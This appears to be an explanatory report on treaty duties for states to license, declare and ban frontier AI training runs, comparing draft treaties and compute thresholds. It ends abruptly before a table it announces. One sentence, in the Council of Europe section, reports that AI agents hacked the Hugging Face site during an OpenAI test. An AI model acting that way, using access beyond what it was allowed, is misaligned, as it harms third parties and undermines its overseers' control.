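# Treaty duties on states to license, declare and restrict frontier AI development

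## Why a treaty on frontier AI must work through national law

Frontier AI means AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several groups have proposed treaties under which states would control the development of these models. States would license the developers, report the largest projects to an international body and make some kinds of development a crime. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires states to regulate and declare parts of their chemical industry.

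A treaty is an agreement between states and creates duties for them. A state party is a state that has consented to the treaty and for which it is in force. Any other state is a non-party and owes nothing under the treaty. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China. A treaty on frontier AI therefore has to change the behaviour of organisations that cannot be parties to it.

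States usually make their treaty duties binding on people and companies by passing a national law, known as implementing legislation. *Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how much depends on that law. Prosecutors charged a Pennsylvania woman under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, after she had spread toxic chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court noted that the convention itself creates obligations only for states, and that American courts enforce it through the statute Congress passed. The Court then read that statute narrowly and ruled in her favour. Some constitutions give treaties direct force in national courts, but even there, a clause such as "each party shall establish a licensing system" gives a judge no rules to apply until the state has set up the system.

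The alternatives to legislation give limited control over companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments that buy access to AI models to get a "kill switch" for emergencies as a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a contract may protect the buyer, but it gives the buyer no say over how the developer trained the model. In September 2026, top executives brought together by President Trump signed a voluntary agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), dealt mainly with self-regulation. A company can leave such an agreement when it becomes inconvenient. An international body could in theory license companies itself, but it would have no police or criminal courts and would need national ones to stop a developer that ignored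 it.

### Training runs, chips and data centres

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those numbers. The computer feeds the model examples, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this a huge number of times. Further training of an existing model also counts as a training run.

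The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which is simply a count of the arithmetic steps. For the first and traditionally largest stage of training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters, all of them used at every step, on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

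Only specialised chips can do this in a useful time. NVIDIA's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run above would take 100,000 H100s about five weeks. The chips sit in data centres, which supply the power and cooling they need. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, with its supporting equipment, draws roughly 150 megawatts.

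The hardware needed for frontier AI makes a treaty more practical than it may sound. Software is easy to hide, but a very large training run requires chip purchases, an electricity supply and a building that inspectors can visit.

### The three duties

The proposals combine three duties. Under the duty to license, a state party must require developers or facilities to hold a licence from a national authority before they carry out a covered activity. Under the duty to declare, it must send the international body formal reports on the covered training runs and facilities on its territory. Under the duty to prohibit, it must criminalise certain conduct, such as training above a fixed size or training without a licence.

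None of these measures does much alone. If training without a licence is not an offence, licensing is in effect voluntary, because a developer faces no penalty for ignoring it. If a state bans training runs above a certain size but does not require licences for runs well below it, the authority has no routine way to monitor runs that come close to the limit, and would probably learn of a breach only after it happened. Licensing also provides the information for the state's declarations, because the authority learns what a company plans to train mainly from its licence application.

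Declarations matter most between rivals. Without them, a government that wanted its own companies ahead could license every applicant and tell nobody. Other parties would suspect this and have little reason to hold their own companies back.

### From treaty text to a company's conduct

Suppose a treaty requires each party to ensure that nobody on its territory begins a training run above a certain size without a licence, and to declare every such run to the international body.

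After the treaty comes into force, this article has no effect inside a company until parliament passes a statute. The statute defines a training run, names the national authority, empowers it to demand records and enter premises, and sets a penalty. The authority then writes licence conditions that turn the general words of the law into instructions. A condition might require the developer to report the planned FLOP, site and start date 30 days ahead, log its chip use throughout, and pause if the run exceeds the planned FLOP by more than a tenth. The company's compliance officer turns the condition into a rule for engineers, and an engineer configures the software that assigns chips to jobs so that it rejects any large job without a licence number. The authority collects the figures, and the government sends them to the international body as its declaration.

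A treaty limit on training can fail at several points in national implementation. If parliament never passes the statute, the state is in breach and other parties may complain, but the company has broken no law and the national authority cannot demand its records. A badly drafted licence condition is harder to notice. If it covers only the training run described in the developer's application, the company can finish that run and keep training the same model for months, taking the total past the limit without breaching its licence. Even if the statute and the condition are both sound, compliance depends on the company's honesty if nobody reads the logs.

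Reporting can also fail when a government withholds figures that a company has properly given it. No domestic rule has failed in that case, but the other parties to the treaty cannot distinguish it from cheating.

The treaty binds state laboratories directly, as parts of the state, so the law is simpler for them than for private ones. Enforcement is probably harder, because the national authority would be policing its own government.

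### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) shows that states can build such a chain through a lawful private industry. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 states parties. Many ordinary chemical products can be turned into a weapon in a step or two. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes, but also mustard gas. A plant that makes more than a tonne of it in a year must report this to its national authority. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention and sends inspectors to the larger producers. Article VII obliges every party to designate a national authority and to use criminal law to apply the ban on chemical weapons to people and companies on its territory, though many parties were slow to pass the laws.

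The CWC lists chemicals by their structure, and a laboratory can test a sample to establish whether a drum contains one of them. AI has no equivalent test, and this difference affects almost every choice a drafter has to make. FLOP measures the computation that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a threshold set in FLOP could be out of date within a few years. The CWC's lists, by contrast, have aged slowly, and the parties first added to them in 2019, 22 years after the convention came into force.

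### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Commentators often call it the first binding international treaty on AI, but a state that signs it only signals an intention. The state becomes bound once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has come into force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and a single ratification, by the European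 Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so all three member-state ratifications were still missing.

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) shows how a treaty relies on national law to carry out its duties, and how much those duties can weaken in the process. Article 1 obliges each party to adopt "legislative, administrative or other measures" to give the convention effect. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3 lets each party choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and the party must file a statement saying which it has chosen.

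By October 2026, three signatories had filed statements on how they will address private actors. Norway will apply the principles to them. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, a regulation it adopted in 2024. The treaty thus reaches companies in the EU through a statute, although the EU adopted that statute two years before ratifying the treaty. The EU's statement covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, a list that does not include training.

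The omission fits the convention's limited scope. Article 3 leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also leaves out national defence, and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. A frontier training run is research and development on a system not yet available for use, so the convention would seldom apply to it. The gap matters because a system can cause harm before it is released. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, refers to an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. The exception for testing might cover such an episode, but it would not cover the training that came before.

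The convention also contains none of the three duties. It has no licensing requirement, and its reporting article covers the measures parties have taken but does not mention individual training runs or data centres. Article 16 obliges parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI, but each state decides whether to impose one, and the frontier proposals concern development rather than use.

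Wade Hoxtell's study of the negotiations, GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), concluded that the compromises on companies and national security will probably weaken the convention, and that its value will depend on ratifications beyond Europe and on what states do at home. Hoxtell also thought these compromises made it easier for a wide range of states to join. Drafters of a frontier AI treaty face a harder version of the same trade-off. A loose duty on private actors may be tolerable in a statement of human-rights principles, but regulating those actors is the main purpose of a licensing treaty.

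### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The most prominent call for something stronger came on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. According to allAfrica, he wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The transparency requirements could lead to a duty to declare AI development. Guterres did not list licences or criminal prohibitions, or specify whether the framework should be a treaty.

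The next day, the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that the companies building AI systems must be held accountable. He said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held the makers of those technologies to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). National regulators issue licences in all three industries, and in aviation they do so under standards that states have agreed by treaty.

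Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The UN's standing forum on the subject, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its next session is scheduled for New York in 2027. The first session included 111 countries that had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, but a licensing treaty needs the participation of the few states where the developers and their data centres are.

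In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to start licensing AI companies immediately, both before development and before release. According to the institute's account of that September week at the UN General Assembly, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. France has gathered 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders behind its Paris Call, which sets out voluntary principles. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing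 to these principles. Governments could hardly enforce that condition without national laws.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned that fast progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. That may well be right. Governments can sign a treaty within weeks of a disaster, but each would still have to pass a statute and staff an authority before the treaty affected any company. Drafters would shorten that delay by writing a model law alongside the treaty text before a crisis occurs.

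## What the published draft treaties would oblige states to do

At least two groups have written out a frontier AI treaty article by article, and neither attached a model law for parliaments to copy. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published theirs in 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, first posted *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues issued a heavily revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Most other proposals only outline duties and institutions in ordinary prose, and lawyers would need to turn them into something a state could sign.

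The full texts set two size thresholds for training runs. Runs above the oversight threshold need a licence, a declaration or monitoring, and runs above the ban threshold are prohibited. All three texts put the ban threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. The trillion-parameter run described earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 120 times that size. The treaties would therefore prohibit frontier AI as companies build it today, and their approval systems would apply to much smaller models.

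### Miotti and Wasil: a ban with national regulation beneath it

Article II of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out the main duties. Each party agrees to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, by both civilians and the military. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each party must require anyone developing or using them to show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards".

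The duty is looser than a licence because the text does not specify whom the developer must satisfy, or whether this has to happen before training. A party could meet it by requiring a government permit for each run or by accepting an annual self-certificate. The article offers rules such as information-security requirements, third-party audits and advance predictions of dangerous capabilities only as examples. The duty is also broad because it covers use. Read literally, it would require a dental practice that drafts its letters with a mid-sized model to show its safeguards.

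The ban also covers possessing and using a system above the threshold, and the text has no exemption for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, many of them open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A state that carried out Article II as written would have to close most of the leading AI services and outlaw copies on private computers. MIRI's texts ban only new training, so existing models could stay in service.

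Article II also bans human-level AI, regardless of how much computation is behind it. The definition covers AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A prosecutor could argue that several models on sale in December 2026 already meet this definition, and the text includes no test that would settle the question.

The text's definition of FLOP could undo the cap altogether. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, meaning calculations on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could claim that a vast run contained hardly any FLOP in the treaty's sense. MIRI's definition closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

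The declaration duty covers hardware but not training runs. Parties must report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". No authority will exist to receive or check these reports until the parties create an agency, and Article VI obliges them only to negotiate in good faith towards one. Suspected development of highly dangerous systems goes to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

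Miotti and Wasil's draft has stricter requirements for emergencies. Under Article IV, each party must develop a plan for halting a training run before, or immediately after, it crosses the ban threshold, and for withdrawing public access to a dangerous model. It must also test the plan regularly. This duty to test may be the most useful part of the treaty for a national authority. Officials can hardly rehearse shutting down a data centre without the legal power to order it, so the state would have to legislate.

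The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, even if neither had a frontier developer or many AI chips. Requiring only two ratifications has some value, since early parties could begin the annual threshold reviews and the talks on an agency while other states decided whether to join. But the ban would bind almost no one capable of breaking it until the United States or China joined.

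### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's researchers want to stop the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone has shown how to build it safely, which they expect could take decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, and they offer their draft as an example for negotiators to revise. It is still the most detailed text available and the clearest illustration of what a strict treaty would require of national law.

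Article I obliges each party not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone within its borders or jurisdiction from doing so, and to forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it. The legal definition of superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no prosecutor could prove that a company intended to build such an AI, Article II presumes this intent in anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation. A state could accept this presumption in a dispute with another state, but copying it into a criminal statute would be harder because many constitutions restrict laws that presume a defendant's intent.

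Article IV sets the ban threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model and 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that predates the agreement. The oversight threshold is 10²² FLOP, below which developers need no permission. Before a training run above that threshold begins, the party must report it to the international body, here named the Coalition Technical Body. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The code may use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains.

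Once an approved run has started, the technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model and may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. A party that discovers an unreported run must halt it, and only the technical body can allow it to resume. The body can authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ban threshold.

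Article V requires each party to ensure that every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents) sits in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty would apply to university departments and small firms that have never trained a frontier model. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could rely on eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

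The agreement also restricts research, because more efficient training methods would undermine the limits in Article IV. Under Article VIII, the technical body decides which research to ban, and each party must then prohibit it. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers, penalises violations and handles accidental discoveries.

Of the articles on training, chips and research, only Article IX requires a national agency, and that agency has no part in approving training runs. A government would presumably need some office to collect code and data from developers and pass them on, but the agreement gives that office no decisions to make.

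### From a world agency to two inspectors

Under MIRI's first text, developers submit plans for training runs above the oversight threshold to an International Superintelligence Agency, and a plan is approved if the agency has not responded after 30 days. The drafters say in the introduction that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, and they borrowed their institutions from existing bodies. The agency has the same three organs as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A conference of all the parties, with one vote each, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects members of an executive council. The council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. A technical secretariat does the daily work.

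The November paper provides for no conference. Its executive council consists of the United States and China, though others could join later. Every proactive decision needs consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. A training run above the oversight threshold needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either can refuse or demand changes, and there is no deadline after which silence counts as consent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the double approval and the vetoes.

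| | MIRI web text | MIRI paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Body representing all parties | Conference, one vote each | None |
| Executive council | 15 states, mostly majority votes | United States and China, by consensus |
| Approval of a run | The agency; silence for 30 days is consent | One American and one Chinese inspector, in writing |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
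| Budget | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members only |

Scher and colleagues defend the new structure by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement could work without them, and that a council of two can change the rules quickly. They add that each country wants to check the other for itself. This last reason seems the strongest, because a national regulator can let standards slip gradually, under-reporting one training run and accepting a weak test on another. A Chinese inspector in a Californian data centre does not depend on the American regulator's honesty. Neither power would readily join a council of 15 that could outvote it on an inspection of its own territory.

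Consensus creates a different weakness, because the whole council must agree to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had violated the treaty. The paper partly makes up for this by having both states run their own verification efforts and by forbidding the technical body to withhold information from them. Those efforts might uncover a breach by one of the two powers, but the council could not act on it. The other power would be left with diplomacy, sanctions, withdrawal or the "Protective Actions" of Article XII, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware.

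The web text imposes its duties in the usual treaty form, "each Party shall", but the revised paper often uses the present tense instead ("each Party does not develop"). This change might matter legally, because negotiators normally write "shall" when they mean to create a binding obligation. Foreign ministry lawyers would probably want to restore it. The revision also replaced "treaty" with "agreement" in the title, which makes no legal difference.

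### Whether this is still national licensing

If a Canadian company wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, the November paper would require Canada to report the plan, with the code and data, to the technical body. An American official and a Chinese official would then travel to the data centre and decide whether the run could start. Canada could not approve the run on its own, but it could still refuse permission under its own law, because nothing in the agreement obliges a party to allow a run.

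The arrangement is reciprocal for the United States and China, because each gives up control over its own companies and gains a say over the other's. Canada gains no such say, since no Canadian inspector has to approve a training run in Shanghai. For most parties, the system amounts to licensing by two foreign governments, enforced through national law. Canada's parliament would have to pass a statute that makes training without the two signatures unlawful, gives foreign inspectors a right of entry and compels the company to open its code to them. If the company challenged a refusal in a Canadian court, the judge would be reviewing a decision made by foreign officials.

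The web text already required approval from the agency rather than from national governments. The paper's main change is to give that decision to two of the parties instead of a body in which every party had a vote. Neither version follows the CWC, which leaves governments to authorise chemical plants. Miotti and Wasil's proposal is closer to the CWC, though with much weaker checking.

Scher and colleagues cite numerical caps as precedents for Article IV: the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974, the 1922 limits on warships and the 1991 limits on nuclear arsenals. None of these required a foreign official to approve a private company's project in advance. For permanent oversight of private sites, they cite the two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant and the inspectors who must be present at slaughterhouses,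 all of whom are domestic officials applying domestic law. Aaron Scher gave a similar caveat about the whole proposal in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying that earlier treaties had done such things only "to some extent".

Staffing the inspections could also be difficult. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, reach the oversight threshold in about a week. Many universities and start-ups could do that, and each run would need two inspectors in person. The paper does not estimate how many inspectors this would take. Any delays would mainly affect smaller organisations, because frontier developers' largest runs would be illegal anyway.

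Drafters who want to keep national licensing could borrow from the first version by having a national authority issue a licence that takes effect after a fixed period unless the international body objects. The 30-day rule in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text is close to this, although there the agency makes the decision from the start. Issuing the licence nationally would leave a domestic decision that courts could review, but it would give rivals less assurance than having their own inspector on site. It would also work only if the international body had enough staff to read the applications in time.

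### The outlines

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) leaves decisions with national regulators. States would require risk assessments and approval before large training runs, reports on data-centre use, and a further check before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. This would involve much less work than approving individual runs, and governments might accept it more easily. But an agency that examines regulators could miss a single prohibited run in a country whose rules looked sound. To support the scheme, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on existing export controls.

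*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and sets out a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The treaty would require a pause only if the institutes found the risks unacceptable. Those risks would include loss of control over AI, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

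A conditional duty to pause is easier to agree to, because a government that doubts the danger can expect never to have to pause. Scher and colleagues object to waiting. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, and that once such a model exists, states must control its use as well as training. The disagreement is about whether the institutes' tests would detect the danger in time. If drafters choose the conditional form, then when each state joins, it needs to give someone the legal power to enforce a pause. Safety institutes usually only test and advise, so a finding of unacceptable risk would achieve little if parliament then had to debate who could act on it.

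ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that national regulators issue separate licences for training, computing facilities and applications. A data-centre operator that could lose its own licence has a reason to check whether its customer holds one, so the regulator does not depend entirely on what the developer discloses. Separate licences also mean more paperwork, and a company that trains models in its own data centres and sells applications would need all three.

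The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss technology and peace organisation, argued in July 2026 for a treaty with a small core of binding duties. A short list gives states fewer reasons to refuse and parliaments less to enact. But omitting either licensing or declarations from the core would weaken the remaining duties.

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 blueprint, is one of three models that Miotti and Wasil name for their own text, along with the CWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for both powers. In its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification,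 reporting and independent audit, and the game theory is of little practical use unless they are right.

The table sets the full texts beside the outlines from Belfield, Scholefield and colleagues, and ControlAI.

| Proposal | Who licenses | What is declared | What is banned | Who may stop a run | What national law must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Each state, in whatever form it chooses | Large concentrations of chips | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI | Each state, under its emergency plan | The bans, safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP, shutdown powers, whistleblower protection |
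| MIRI web text | The international agency | Runs from 10²² FLOP; chip clusters | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some research | The agency | The bans, a research agency with penalties, access for inspectors |
| MIRI paper | American and Chinese inspectors jointly | Runs from 10²² FLOP, with code and data; chip clusters | As in the web text, with a narrower research ban | Either inspector before the start; the technical body afterwards | As in the web text, plus legal force for the inspectors' decisions |
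| Belfield | National regulators | Data-centre use | Large runs and releases without approval | National regulators | Risk assessment, approval before training, checks before release |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No licence as such; safety institutes oversee audits | Evidence for the audits | Further development after a finding of unacceptable risk | The network of institutes | Audit duties and a power to enforce a pause |
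| ControlAI | National regulators, with three kinds of licence | Information in licence applications | Superintelligence; covered activity without a licence | National regulators | Licensing of training, computing facilities and applications |

### What the drafts leave blank

Much of MIRI's text refers to annexes that nobody has written. These would define an AI chip precisely and set out how to monitor an approved run and certify that a chip has been destroyed. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. That is a fair defence of postponing inspection procedures but a weak defence of postponing definitions, because a parliament cannot write a clear offence around a term that negotiators have yet to settle. The CWC already included its lists of chemicals when states signed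 it.

The draft treaties contain almost no provisions on penalties. Miotti and Wasil's treaty prohibits conduct without requiring states to make it a crime. In MIRI's paper, the article on research provides for proportionate and deterrent penalties, but Article IV has no equivalent for training above the ban threshold. A party could arguably comply by imposing a fine that a large developer would treat as a business cost.

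None of the full texts explains what happens to a training run already under way when the treaty enters into force. MIRI's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of an AI "created before" that date, but it is unclear whether a half-trained model counts as created. Its owner could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars by then and would probably go to court.

A developer whose run is refused also cannot appeal, because only states can use the dispute procedure in MIRI's paper. The company would have to persuade its government to complain. The government named in the complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the case goes to the executive council, which decides by consensus and includes the government whose inspector refused the run.

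## Deciding which developers, training runs and facilities are covered

A developer needs to know before starting a training run whether the run requires a licence, and an inspector needs to be able to reach the same answer afterwards. The trigger for requiring a licence should therefore be measurable in advance and hard to dispute later. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in the run, the size of the chip cluster, the model's measured ability and the company's spending.

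### What each trigger catches

Most drafters base coverage on training compute, measured in FLOP, because a developer has to plan it before booking the chips. But a FLOP threshold can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a vetoed 2024 California bill.

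It can also be unclear which FLOP to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that generates synthetic training data, or the work a developer repeats when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, raises a similar problem. The model generates many attempts, and the developer then uses their scores to adjust its parameters. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, but it is unclear whether this includes generating the attempts or only adjusting the parameters. A developer who counted only the adjustments could leave out much of the computation.

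Cluster size is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips before any training begins. The drafts convert different chips into H100-equivalents using each chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Six chips that each have three times an H100's capacity would count as 18 H100s and exceed a limit of 16. But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are used for, so the limit also covers data centres that only run existing models.

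Measured capability is the criterion closest to what the treaty is meant to control, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to use it if a model's abilities could be predicted before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 report for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Capability tests would probably work better as a condition of the licence than as a way to decide who is covered, with a bad result leading to a pause.

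A newer candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. A developer can track the loss during a run and stop at a limit, and the measure reflects better methods as well as more computation. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

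Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently or train on different data, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A treaty that used these scores would need a common test text that no developer had trained on. OpenAI took its test text from its own code, which it would probably not share with a Chinese competitor.

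Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of training runs. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This would spare small firms and cover risks that a threshold for training runs misses, such as the theft of a powerful training method. The argument is persuasive for an American statute but weaker for a treaty, because state laboratories may keep their budgets secret. Spending is also a poor basis for a ban, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, which would cost less than $1 million at a rental price of $3 an hour.

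| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs by any developer | Better methods; gains made in use | Yes, from the plan |
| Cluster size | Any site able to do large runs | What the chips are doing | Yes, by counting |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that tests fail to find | No |
| Pretraining loss | Strong base models, however trained | Reinforcement learning | Only as a forecast |
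| Company spending | All the work of the largest developers | Cheap runs; secret state projects | Yes, from accounts and budgets |

A treaty can use different triggers for different duties. A company's spending could determine whether it needs a general licence, cluster size could determine which sites a state must declare, and training compute could determine which runs the state must prohibit.

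### Setting run and facility thresholds together

An H100 working at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 8.55 × 10¹⁹ a day. The length of a run is then:

days = FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 8.55 × 10¹⁹)

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
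| 100,000 H100s | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

These times are shorter than the five weeks given earlier for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because that estimate assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

Scher and colleagues chose their facility limit based on how long training runs would take. Sixteen undeclared H100s can pass the oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP in a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are economically sub-optimal. Nine months on 16 H100s yields about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over a third of the ban threshold. A commercial developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods than to start a very long run, but a group that cannot get them has less reason to wait, so this margin may be less secure than it looks.

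If negotiators raised the facility threshold to 1,000 H100s to spare universities but left the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, an undeclared site could complete a prohibited run in 12 days. If they raised the ban to 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the facility limit at 16 H100s, states would have to find clusters that would need two centuries to complete a prohibited run. With the ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, a facility limit of about 1,600 H100s, or roughly $50 million of chips at 2025 prices, would preserve the two-year margin. Sites of that size are fewer and easier to find. Scher and colleagues expect finding clusters to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

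No practical facility limit can protect the oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP in the same way. To ensure that undeclared hardware would need at least two years to reach it, anything with more than about a sixth of the computing power of one H100 would have to be declared. Licensing small runs on small clusters therefore depends largely on developers coming forward.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 hours, so a declaration checked only by occasional visits would give little assurance. Scher and colleagues propose that parties accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster.

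### How fixed thresholds age

As training methods improve, less computation is needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold fall each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three other estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a much faster fall of 16-fold to 60-fold each year among models from 2023 to 2025. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

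The table takes a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today and shows what the same ability would need later.
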